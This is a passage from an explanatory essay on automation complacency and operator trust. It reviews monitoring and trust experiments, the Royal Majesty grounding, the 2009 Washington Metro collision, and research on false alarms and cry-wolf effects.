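It also shows that how often an operator should look depends heavily on the penalty for missing a malfunction. If the penalty rises from 100 points to 1,000, the operator of the 99% reliable automation should go back to looking every ten seconds. In an aircraft, a missed engine fault might have enormous consequences. A missed fault in a laboratory has no such consequences, so unless the experimenters say how much it counts against poor tracking, each participant has to guess. Someone who decides that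 tracking is the main task may look complacent only because they weighed the tasks differently from the experimenter.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) presents a standard of this kind for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model scores how a participant divides attention between the tasks, and that score can be compared with the best possible score. Bagheri and Jamieson found that the best strategy should be the same however reliable the automation was, much as the first two columns of the table share a best interval.

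Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments and concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance of participants with constant, highly reliable automation. These participants did monitor in a more "expensive" way, as complacency would suggest, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If the automation's good record had gradually made them neglectful, their monitoring should have become less efficient. They may instead have been learning how to do three things at once.

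This argument counts against one account of complacency, in which neglect grows with experience. It is less convincing against the broader claim that people monitor constant, reliable automation too little, because their monitoring can improve steadily and still fall short of the optimum. The conclusion also depends on the costs the modellers chose.

The objection does not explain away the 1993 result either. If the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability, the group that detected 33% of the malfunctions the automation missed and the group that detected 82% cannot both have been following it, unless they looked equally often and one group took in much less. Either the first group monitored too little, or the second monitored too much and did worse on other tasks. We cannot tell which from the detection rates alone. This hardly matters to a cockpit designer, because a 33% chance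 of catching a serious fault is too low even if the pilot has divided their attention perfectly. In that case, telling pilots to be more vigilant would be pointless, and the remedy would be to give them less to do or a better alarm.

### Trust and where people look

The 1993 experiment gives some reason to doubt the common explanation for complacency, that people stop checking automation because they trust it. The participants who monitored badly included people whose automation missed almost half of all malfunctions, and it is hard to see why they would have trusted it. Parasuraman and colleagues identified constant reliability, whether high or low, as the condition that induced complacency. Perhaps the automation with varying reliability kept people alert because its performance regularly dropped.

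Muir and Moray found that operators watched automation less when they trusted it more, but other early studies that measured both trust and monitoring found weak or mixed relations. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people monitor an automated system while flying by hand in two experiments. Detection tended to be worse when trust was higher. However, people trust more reliable automation more and also have fewer failures to practise on, so trust and poor detection may rise together without one causing the other.

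*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of three experiments that measured trust and eye movements in the same people. Following Lee and See, it distinguished trust based on the automation's performance from trust based on its process and its purpose. People with higher performance-based trust looked less at the automated monitoring task. The analysis found no such relation for trust based on process or purpose.

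This is the most direct evidence that people look less at automation they trust, and it makes sense that this would depend specifically on trust in the machine's track record. But three experiments are too few to establish how strong the relation is. Causation could also run the other way, because a person who rarely looks at the automation sees fewer of its failures and so has less reason to give it a low rating.

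*Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) followed the two measures over three sessions, in which 75 participants did tracking and monitoring tasks with a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Performance-based trust rose over the sessions, and participants looked at the monitoring task less and less. It made no difference whether the experimenters described the system as automation or as something more autonomous.

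Sato, Chancey and Yamani suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust to what the system can do. That would be true if trust began too low, but it is less clear that people were right to pay less attention to a system that was wrong three times in ten. Average trust rose and average looking fell over the same sessions, but the two changes may have had separate causes. Tiredness or growing skill at tracking could explain the drop in looking.

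Workload can even reverse the relation between trust and monitoring. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust Towards Imperfect Automation* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people looked at the automated task less often when the tracking became harder, and also trusted the automation less. They were presumably too busy to look. An investigator who inferred high trust from their eye movements would have been wrong.

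Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments*, describes an experiment on whether trust explains what people do when automation makes errors. Participants did planning tasks for air taxis and similar aircraft, using an aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Some of the imperfect aids were prone to false alarms and others to misses. Both kinds of error lowered trust. This loss of trust statistically accounted for the change in how people responded to the aid's signals, but not for their willingness to go along with the aid when it gave no signal.

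The second behaviour leads to missed failures, because an aid that has missed something gives no signal. People became less willing to accept the silence of an aid that often missed things, but their trust ratings did not account for this change. Yamani concedes that error rates of around 30% in the group's previous experiments were unrealistically high, and the research programme is now turning to highly reliable automation.

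Researchers can also use driving simulators to test whether people who trust automation monitor it less. *How Can I Trust You?* notes that some earlier driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others found none. In its own experiment, 40 drivers could watch videos while the car drove itself. On a sunny drive with reliable automation, they rated their trust at 5.7 out of 7 on average and looked at the video 42% of the time. On a second drive, with heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing half their pay, trust fell to 3.8 and video watching to 27%.

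Trust and monitoring changed together here, but rain and swerving are good reasons to watch the road even if drivers trust the car. In the third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Drivers immediately trusted it less and watched the road more. Once the car was driving normally again, their monitoring soon returned to its earlier level, but their trust took longer to recover.

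Studies also disagree about which glances count as monitoring. *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues) found that drivers with higher trust looked more at the displays inside the car, which could be taken as neglect of the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) treated more time on the instrument panel as a sign of better monitoring, because the panel shows whether the automation is on. In that study, the group with lower trust looked at the panel more.

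Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people make five simulated city drives each, in a car that steered and braked for itself but required them to keep watching. The car handed control back to 23 of them several times on every drive, with four seconds' warning, and never to the other 22. A camera tracked every driver's gaze and set off warnings if they looked away for too long. Near the end of the last drive, the car passed a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier without slowing down or giving any warning.

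Of the 22 drivers whose car had never asked for help, 19 intervened only after passing the sign, and two hit the barrier. Of the 23 in the other group, 15 intervened after the sign and one crashed. The second group also reacted faster on average. Both groups had spent roughly 20% of their time looking away from the road, so a camera that checked only where drivers were looking would have shown little difference between them.

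The drivers who reacted faster also trusted the car less, but lower trust may not explain their faster reactions. They had reported lower trust before the first drive, when the car had not yet handed control back to anyone. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies some months apart, so the drivers may have differed from the start. Those in the second group had also taken over about 20 times by the final drive, and this practice could have made them quicker whether or not it changed their trust.

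## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty missed a navigation failure for about 33 hours. The instruments they relied on showed the ship on its planned route, whereas the malfunctions that people missed in the flight simulations were visible on a gauge. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was.

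The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Because the ship grounded in international waters, the NTSB had no jurisdiction of its own. It took part in a Coast Guard inquiry, but could not question witnesses separately or demand records. Nobody had measured the officers' trust in their equipment, so the evidence about it comes from what they did on the voyage and what they said under oath afterwards.

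### A loose cable

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard, bound for Boston, 677 miles away. About half an hour later the navigator compared the positions from the ship's two radio-navigation receivers. The GPS receiver used satellites and was accurate to within 100 metres. The Loran-C receiver used transmitters on land and was less accurate that far from the US coast. The two positions agreed to within about a mile.

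The GPS signal first dropped out at 12:52 and was permanently lost by 13:11. The antenna cable had separated from its connector. The cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people could kick it or trip over it, but the investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose.

Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for wind or current. An east-northeast wind pushed the ship off its route by about half a mile an hour, which added up to 17 miles over 33 hours.

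The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant it had no satellite solution. The letters stayed on its small screen for the rest of the voyage, but the screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

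### Why the display still looked normal

The officers' console had an autopilot and a radar screen with a map of the planned route over the radar picture. Both took the ship's position from the GPS receiver, which now marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank or frozen positions, or none at all, while the receiver's designers expected other equipment to check the mark. The industry's data standard did not define a way to signal dead reckoning.

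The autopilot steered by the estimated positions, and the map showed the ship on its planned route. As a safeguard, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate and would sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted, and the alarm never sounded. On average, the ship drifted another 200 metres about every 13 minutes.

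The officers had some reason to count on this alarm. The ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes, which made the calculated position jump. The map then jerked about on the screen, and the alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping", and it became much rarer after the company moved the antenna in February 1995. The officers had probably learned from it that a GPS failure would be obvious. In the June failure, the wrong position moved smoothly, so the alarm could not detect the error.

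The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the alarm was a backup, but the officers had come to rely on the alarm alone. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry.

### What the officers knew at the time

The table separates what was in front of the officers from what investigators worked out afterwards.

| Time | What the officers had | What investigators found later |
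|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 13:11 | A steady map and no loud alarm | The satellite signal had gone |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A radar echo where they expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts' reports of a yellow light and then several high red lights | The red lights were on Nantucket |
| 20:42 | Possibly, radio calls to a "cruise boat", mixed with talk in Portuguese | Two fishing boats had seen the ship in the wrong place |
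| About 21:20 | No sign of the second buoy | The ship was more than 16 miles from the lanes |
| About 22:15 | A lookout's report of blue and white water ahead | The ship was among the Nantucket Shoals |
| 22:25 | The ship aground | The GPS position was 17 miles out |

Every hour, on the captain's orders, the watch officers copied the coordinates from the GPS screen onto a paper chart. They all testified that they had not seen "DR" or "SOL" on the screen during the voyage, although they knew what the letters meant. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), which retells the voyage from the crew's side, notes that the letters were about a sixth of the size of the coordinates. When the captain visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the radar map. The two always matched because both used positions from the same GPS receiver, so more frequent plotting would have made no difference.

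An independent Loran-C receiver stood beside the GPS, but the second officer testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the ship 14 miles southwest of its route by 17:00, and investigators found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

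Lützhöft and Dekker object that it takes mental effort to judge a position error from two sets of numbers without plotting them. That may excuse overlooking a difference of a mile. But by late afternoon the two longitudes should have differed by about a quarter of a degree, and an officer looking for a discrepancy could hardly have missed that.

The chief officer misidentified the first buoy, which marked the entrance to the traffic lanes, partly through bad luck. He picked up a radar echo at the time, bearing and distance he expected, but it came from another buoy about 15 miles west-southwest of the first. The ship happened to be off course by nearly the same distance in nearly the same direction. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye. The radar echo did not depend on GPS, but the map he used to identify the buoy did. He probably believed that he had confirmed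 the position by a second method. When he told the master that they had passed the buoy, he did not mention that he had identified it only by radar, and the master did not ask.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and soon reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Lützhöft and Dekker call this normal practice near the coast, because it makes nearby dangers easier to see. The shorter range also kept Nantucket off the screen. When the lookouts reported the lights, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. The red lights were on radio towers that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. When the master came to the bridge shortly afterwards, the second officer did not mention any of the lights to him.

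The second officer never saw the second buoy, but twice told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up.

The depth sounder could also have exposed the error. Officers normally set its alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero to stop it sounding continually, and on this voyage nobody had changed it back. At the usual setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

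Some of the evidence that the ship was off course was much weaker at the time than it looks now. The fishermen who saw the ship were alarmed, but they said so to each other in Portuguese. Their calls in English sounded routine and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond to the calls, if he heard them.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved without warning. The second officer took the wheel, and the master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt and no oil spilled. Five tugs pulled the ship free the next evening. Repairs cost about $2 million, and the company lost about $5 million in revenue.

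### What the Board blamed

The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them for it, faults in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed weak international standards for training and equipment.

The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and stood watches alone after three weeks of instruction from colleagues. The instruction had no set curriculum or test, and because it took place during routine running, he had probably seen few failures. The autopilot's manufacturer sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any and no international rule required them. In a circular, the company told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not specify how or require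 them to compare GPS with Loran-C.

The Board criticised three design features: the remote receiver, the brief chirp and the unconnected alarm. The autopilot could accept either GPS or Loran-C but could not compare them, so one broken connection was enough to give the whole system a false position. An analysis of how each component could fail, and with what effects, would probably have revealed this weakness before the ship sailed. The manufacturer had foreseen the human side of the problem, and its manual warned of situations in which "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

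Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticised the Board for concentrating on automation and almost leaving out basic navigation. The criticism fairly describes the statement of probable cause, but the Board also said in its detailed findings that the chief and second officers neglected good watchkeeping, and that the missing buoy and strange lights should have outweighed the display.

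### Too much trust, or too little evidence?

The Board essentially blamed overtrust. It suggested that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable service, citing the 1993 complacency experiment. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that the Board judged the officers using knowledge the officers did not have. They distinguish data that were available, such as two small letters on a screen, from data that a busy person could take in and understand. They argue that the officers did not ignore any warnings, because nothing that happened looked like a warning to the officers.

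For most of the voyage, the record supports Lützhöft and Dekker. The officers kept plotting positions, and the master kept checking on them. They had also responded to GPS trouble when it set off the alarm. During chopping, they stopped the map from jumping by switching the autopilot to another mode, then silenced the alarm. Their response is somewhat worrying, because it let them keep using a map whose error they did not know. But chopping lasted only minutes, and they would probably not have continued this way for 33 hours with a continuous alarm.

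Hidden evidence explains the neglect of Loran-C less well, because the receiver was working and within reach. An officer who trusted GPS less would have had a reason to plot the Loran-C position. Hidden evidence also does not explain the last two hours, when the evidence came from outside the automated system. The second officer knew at the time that he had not seen the buoy, and the ship's written procedures required him to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time.

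Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, by reporting the buoy, the officer may have meant that the ship had reached the buoy's position. But the master had asked whether he had seen it. When the GPS and the radar conflicted, the officer doubted the radar, which is the clearest sign of overtrust in the record. Another possible explanation is that, six weeks into the job, he did not want to admit to the master that he had missed a buoy.

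The two explanations are compatible, and Lützhöft and Dekker write that everyone trusted the map, the GPS and the alarm. The officers' trust matched the receiver's long record of reliability but not its condition on that voyage, and the equipment gave them little reason to trust it less. Either a noticeable alarm or a habit of plotting Loran-C positions would probably have prevented the grounding. The depth alarm fits neither explanation, because somebody seems simply to have forgotten to reset it.

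### The same failure in 2022

Ships can still have several position displays that all depend on one receiver. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) describes a bulk carrier that passed less than 200 metres from a reef on the Great Barrier Reef in May 2022, instead of the normal distance of about 1,500 metres. The ship had three GPS units, but a selector switch fed only one of them to both electronic charts and both radars. That unit gave wrong positions while indicating that its accuracy was acceptable, so no alarm sounded.

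The pilot had brought a portable navigation unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors, so it showed the same wrong position. Ten minutes before the ship reached the reef, the second mate cross-checked the position using the distance and bearing of a navigation light, but took both figures from the electronic chart, so the result put the ship on its planned track. The pilot saved the ship by noticing that the real light was showing red, the colour for unsafe water, and ordering a turn.

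A louder alarm would not necessarily have helped either crew for long. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes an incident in which several alarms warned of a lost GPS signal around a change of watch, and some displays switched to dead reckoning. The officer going off duty had seen similar faults before and assumed that his relief knew what to do. The alarms repeated for ten minutes on several systems. The crew silenced them by acknowledging them and took no further action.

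## Ignored alarms and distrusted automatic trains on the Washington Metro

In 2009 the computers in the Washington Metro's control centre deleted thousands of alarms a week without any action by staff. Some of those alarms concerned a stretch of track near Fort Totten station where the equipment had stopped detecting trains. On 22 June one train ran into the back of another there. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. Metro then took all its trains out of automatic mode and did not begin restoring automatic operation until December 2024.

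Staff paid little attention to the alarms before the crash, and Metro stopped running trains automatically after it. Whether either response reflected mistrust depends on how the equipment worked, which the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains in detail.

### How the track lost a train

Metro's network has about 3,000 electrically separate sections of track, called track circuits. On the main lines they are between 39 and 1,565 feet long. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. While the signal arrives, it keeps a relay energised, which indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay loses power, and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken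 wire has the same effect, so trains stop unnecessarily but safely.

Automatic train protection uses this information to set a speed limit for each train and transmits the limit through the track. A train that receives no limit defaults to 0 mph and stops. A separate system, automatic train operation, drives the train and stops it at platforms. An operator can switch to manual driving, but the protection system still enforces the limit.

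On 17 June a maintenance crew replaced part of a 738-foot track circuit called B2-304 and had to raise the transmitter's power to make the circuit work. At the higher power, the amplifier gave off stray pulses strong enough to reach the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised while a train stood on the section, which the fail-safe design did not prevent because it guarded only against a missing signal.

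Over the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Each train lost its speed limit and began to slow, then coasted into the next section, where the equipment detected it again. Investigators found no record that any operator had reported this. On 22 June train 214 entered the section at only about 25 mph, close behind another train, and stopped entirely inside it. The following train, 112, had stopped automatically some way back. After 39 seconds it received a limit of 55 mph, accelerated, and hit train 214 less than a minute later.

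### What the train operators trusted

The NTSB thought that the operator of train 112 had probably come to trust the automation, and cited the 1993 complacency experiment, as it had for the Royal Majesty. When her train stopped, she told the passengers that there was another train ahead, although she could not have seen one from there. But her trust probably did not cause the crash. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train ahead, and she applied the emergency brake. The NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the other train came into full view.

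Metro operators had caught the same kind of failure in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station stopped detecting trains. Two operators running in automatic mode each saw a stationary train ahead and braked. By their own estimates, one stopped about 50 feet short and the other about 20. Two cases are too few to show how often operators would catch such a failure, but both operators were still watching the track even though they used the automation routinely.

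The operator of train 214 had often refused to use automatic mode, against Metro's rules. He objected to where it stopped trains at platforms, and preferred to pull further forward to be sure that the whole train was inside the station before the doors opened. Driving manually did not protect him from the failed circuit, because manual trains depend on the same detection system. It may have contributed to the crash, since he was driving well below the speed limit and a slower train is more likely to stop inside a faulty section. The NTSB pointed out that congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way. The operator could see errors in where automatic mode stopped trains, but he could not see errors in the train detection. When his speed limit fell to zero, he trusted the detection system and assumed that he was too close to the train ahead.

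### About 8,000 alarms a week

Software in the control centre checked for patterns that real trains could not produce. It gave one type of alarm when a track circuit reported a train in isolation, which happened about 5,000 times a week. It gave another when a circuit read as vacant although neighbouring circuits suggested a train was there, which happened about 3,000 times a week. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds across three control consoles. About 100 circuits produced most of them. Many of the alarms came from "bobbing", in which a circuit flickers between vacant and occupied with no train present.

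Because bobbing was so common, Metro classed both types of alarm as minor. Minor alarms disappeared after 60 seconds if nobody responded, whereas somebody had to acknowledge and delete a major one. An icon also marked the faulty section on the controllers' map, but only until the circuit seemed to be working again. Bobbing circuits could also create "ghost" trains on the map, and the software removed more than 1,000 of these a week. Under one of its rules, the software deleted any train, without giving an alarm, if its track circuits had all read vacant for 30 seconds. That rule could also remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

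The NTSB concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. The Board inferred the desensitisation from the number of alarms, without measuring anyone's attitude. The Board also found that it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, so even a controller who believed every one would have had no obvious procedure to follow.

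The technicians had a better chance to find the fault. The crew that fitted the new part reported that B2-304 was bobbing and then went off duty. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the crash. Soon after the report, other technicians tested the circuit by laying a wire across the rails to imitate a train. They placed it near one end, where the circuit detected it. They also noticed the bobbing but did not tell the maintenance centre.

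After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, Metro's engineers had issued instructions to test the middle of each circuit as well as the ends, because a circuit can detect a train at its ends but miss one in the middle. The NTSB concluded that this procedure would have exposed the fault, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. A supervisor said of the attitude to repairs, "The mentality now is move trains."

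Metro did not regard bobbing as a threat to safety. This made sense as long as circuits always failed by reporting trains that were not there, since a false report only delays traffic. Staff seem to have discounted the alarms partly because they trusted the protection system too much. They had evidence that some track circuits were faulty, but expected them to fail safely.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

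Controllers would have faced many false alarms even with much better equipment, because the hazard was rare. A hypothetical detector might make 100,000 checks, with the hazard present in 1 of every 1,000. If it caught 99% of hazards and gave a false alarm in 5% of hazard-free checks, it would produce 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a rare event.

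| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 |
| Silence | 1 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are true. The detector is wrong in only about 5% of its checks, but there are 999 safe checks for every dangerous one, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. If the hazard were present in half the checks, as faults are in many laboratory tasks, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

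To make half the alarms true while still catching 99% of hazards, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more hazards. If it gave false alarms in 0.1% of safe checks but caught only 80% of hazards, about 44% of its alarms would be true, and it would miss 20 of every 100 hazards instead of one.

An operator who expects any given alarm from the original detector to be false is therefore well calibrated, but may still be wrong to ignore the alarms. About one alarm in 51 is true, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if responding to a true alarm prevents a harm more than 51 times as bad as the burden of one response. A fatal collision is far more than 51 times as bad as having to check a track circuit. However, staff who make 50 fruitless checks for every useful one may run out of time,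 and the calculation assumes that they have a useful check to make.

A second, more selective test can make the work manageable. After Rosslyn, Metro's engineers wrote software that searched stored records for sections that became vacant less than three seconds after the next section became occupied. Even a four-car train cannot clear a section that fast, so the pattern suggests that the circuit has stopped detecting a train. The engineers recommended running the search once a month. Managers told a Metro official that staff had been doing this, but he found no record of it. After the Fort Totten crash, Metro ran a modified version twice a day.

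### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

People can respond to a warning system with compliance and reliance, which can change independently. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in the context of warnings, means taking no precautions while the system is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on what share of alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence means safety. With the detector in the table, an operator should doubt each alarm but can safely rely on silence, which is wrong less than once in 90,000.

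Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people separate compliance and reliance in this way. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

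False alarms made people slow to act on true ones. After a true alarm, students took an average of 1.69 seconds to report the failure with the false-alarm-prone aid and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid. Students with no aid took about 0.9 seconds. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, so they were checking the gauge before they responded rather than ignoring the aid. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms, which suggests their checks were not very accurate.

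More surprisingly, false alarms also affected what people did when the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so students could have concentrated on the joystick until it sounded. But their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which Dixon and colleagues took as a sign that they were watching the gauge anyway. This loss of reliance hardly affected their decisions. They correctly reported no failure in 92% of silent trials, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid.

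One possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Anyone who checks the gauge can see that an alarm is false, but may never find out about a failure that caused no alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove this difference by telling 60 students after every trial whether they had been right. The students searched blurred images for a particular digit after seeing a red cue, which meant the digit was there, or a green cue, which meant it was not. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones.

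*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of false alarms and misses more clearly. In its experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, which is roughly what they should do. The experiment compared two imperfect aids, so false alarms may still have reduced reliance, though less than misses did.

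False alarms reduced compliance in both experiments that tested this, but the evidence that they also reduce reliance is mixed. The two groups in the drone experiment had similar trust but used their aids differently. A manager who knew only that operators had lost trust in a warning system therefore could not predict whether they would respond slowly to alarms or constantly check the system when no alarm sounded.

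### Cry wolf in air traffic control

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms or respond to them late after too many false ones. Air traffic control is a good place to look for it because its collision-warning computers give many unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at US centres handling aircraft between airports. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 study of West African airspace, classed 313 of 315 collision alerts as false.

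Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined recorded aircraft tracks around 495 alerts at US centres. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the high false-alarm rate did not appear to cause a cry-wolf effect in this setting.

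The result is reassuring, but *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the analysis, covered only five facilities. A comparison of so few could easily miss a modest effect. The controllers also had more true alerts than false ones, unlike the operator in the invented example. Most importantly, they could judge the danger for themselves by looking at the aircraft on radar. Metro's controllers had no comparable check, because their map and alarms both depended on the track circuits.

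Busy operators without that experience may behave differently. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alerting system helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less with the alerts and did the flying task better. They may therefore have complied less partly because they sensibly chose to concentrate on flying.

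The crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, on 8 January 1989 is a familiar example of pilots supposedly distrusting an instrument. A fan blade broke in the left engine, but the crew shut down the right one. The left engine later failed during the approach, and 47 of the 126 people aboard died. The left engine's vibration gauge had given a very high reading, but such gauges had a poor reputation from older aircraft. In their 1990 report, investigators from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended a review of pilots' attitudes to the gauges, but did not list distrust of them among the causes. They found that the pilots reacted too soon and throttled back the right engine without taking in the readings on the engine instruments. The noise and shuddering then stopped, which persuaded the pilots that they had chosen correctly. Distrust may have been one reason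 they did not take in the vibration reading, but haste is enough to explain it.

### Fifteen years of manual driving

Metro had good reason to be cautious in the summer of 2009, because nobody knew how many other track circuits could fail to detect a train. From late October to the end of December, technicians tested 1,482 circuits for stray pulses. They found that the pulses had spread to the receiver in 82 circuits, and in eight they were strong enough to need correction. The NTSB recommended removing all the older circuit modules of the type that had failed.

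Driving by hand did not correct this fault, because the same track circuits set the speed limits for manual trains. A manual train could receive a false 55 mph limit, as train 112 did. An operator controlling the speed may watch the track more closely and brake sooner, which gives some protection where the view is clear. But manual operators also tend to drive more slowly in heavy traffic, and slower trains are more likely to stop inside a faulty section. The direct remedies were to repair the circuits and test them properly.

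Automatic train operation was ultimately found not to be at fault, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*, but Metro did not restore it at first because it was dealing with other safety problems. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay was due to mistrust. The crash may have damaged the reputation of automatic driving as a whole. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people similarly trusted a perfectly reliable drone less when they also supervised an unreliable one. Once Metro had dealt with the faulty circuits, the collision no longer justified keeping trains in manual mode, and any further delay needed another reason, such as poor maintenance or staff who had lost practice with the system.

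Metro brought automatic driving back one group of lines at a time. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator created after the crash, had to agree before each stage (*Annual Report on WMSC Operations*, 2026). The time savings in the table are Metro's own figures, from Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

| Lines | Return to automatic driving | Reduction in end-to-end time |
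|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 December 2024 | 8 minutes in total |
| Green and Yellow | 23 May 2025 | 1–2 minutes |
| Blue, Orange and Silver | 15 June 2025 | About 3 minutes |

The faster journeys are not due to automation alone, because Metro also raised train speeds, to as much as 75 mph in places. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) repeats Metro's statement that no automatic train had passed a red signal since December 2024. However, the known failures at Rosslyn and Fort Totten were four years apart, so six months is too short to measure the risk of another.

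The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 station overruns on the Red Line between December 2024 and April 2025, or at least 44 a month. The entire network had 144 in 2023, or 12 a month. The count includes trivial errors, since some overruns on the first day were as short as a foot. A longer overrun can leave doors beyond the platform, which is the danger that the operator of train 214 had worried about in 2009. His refusal to use automatic mode still broke the rules, but the later figures suggest that his concern was reasonable.

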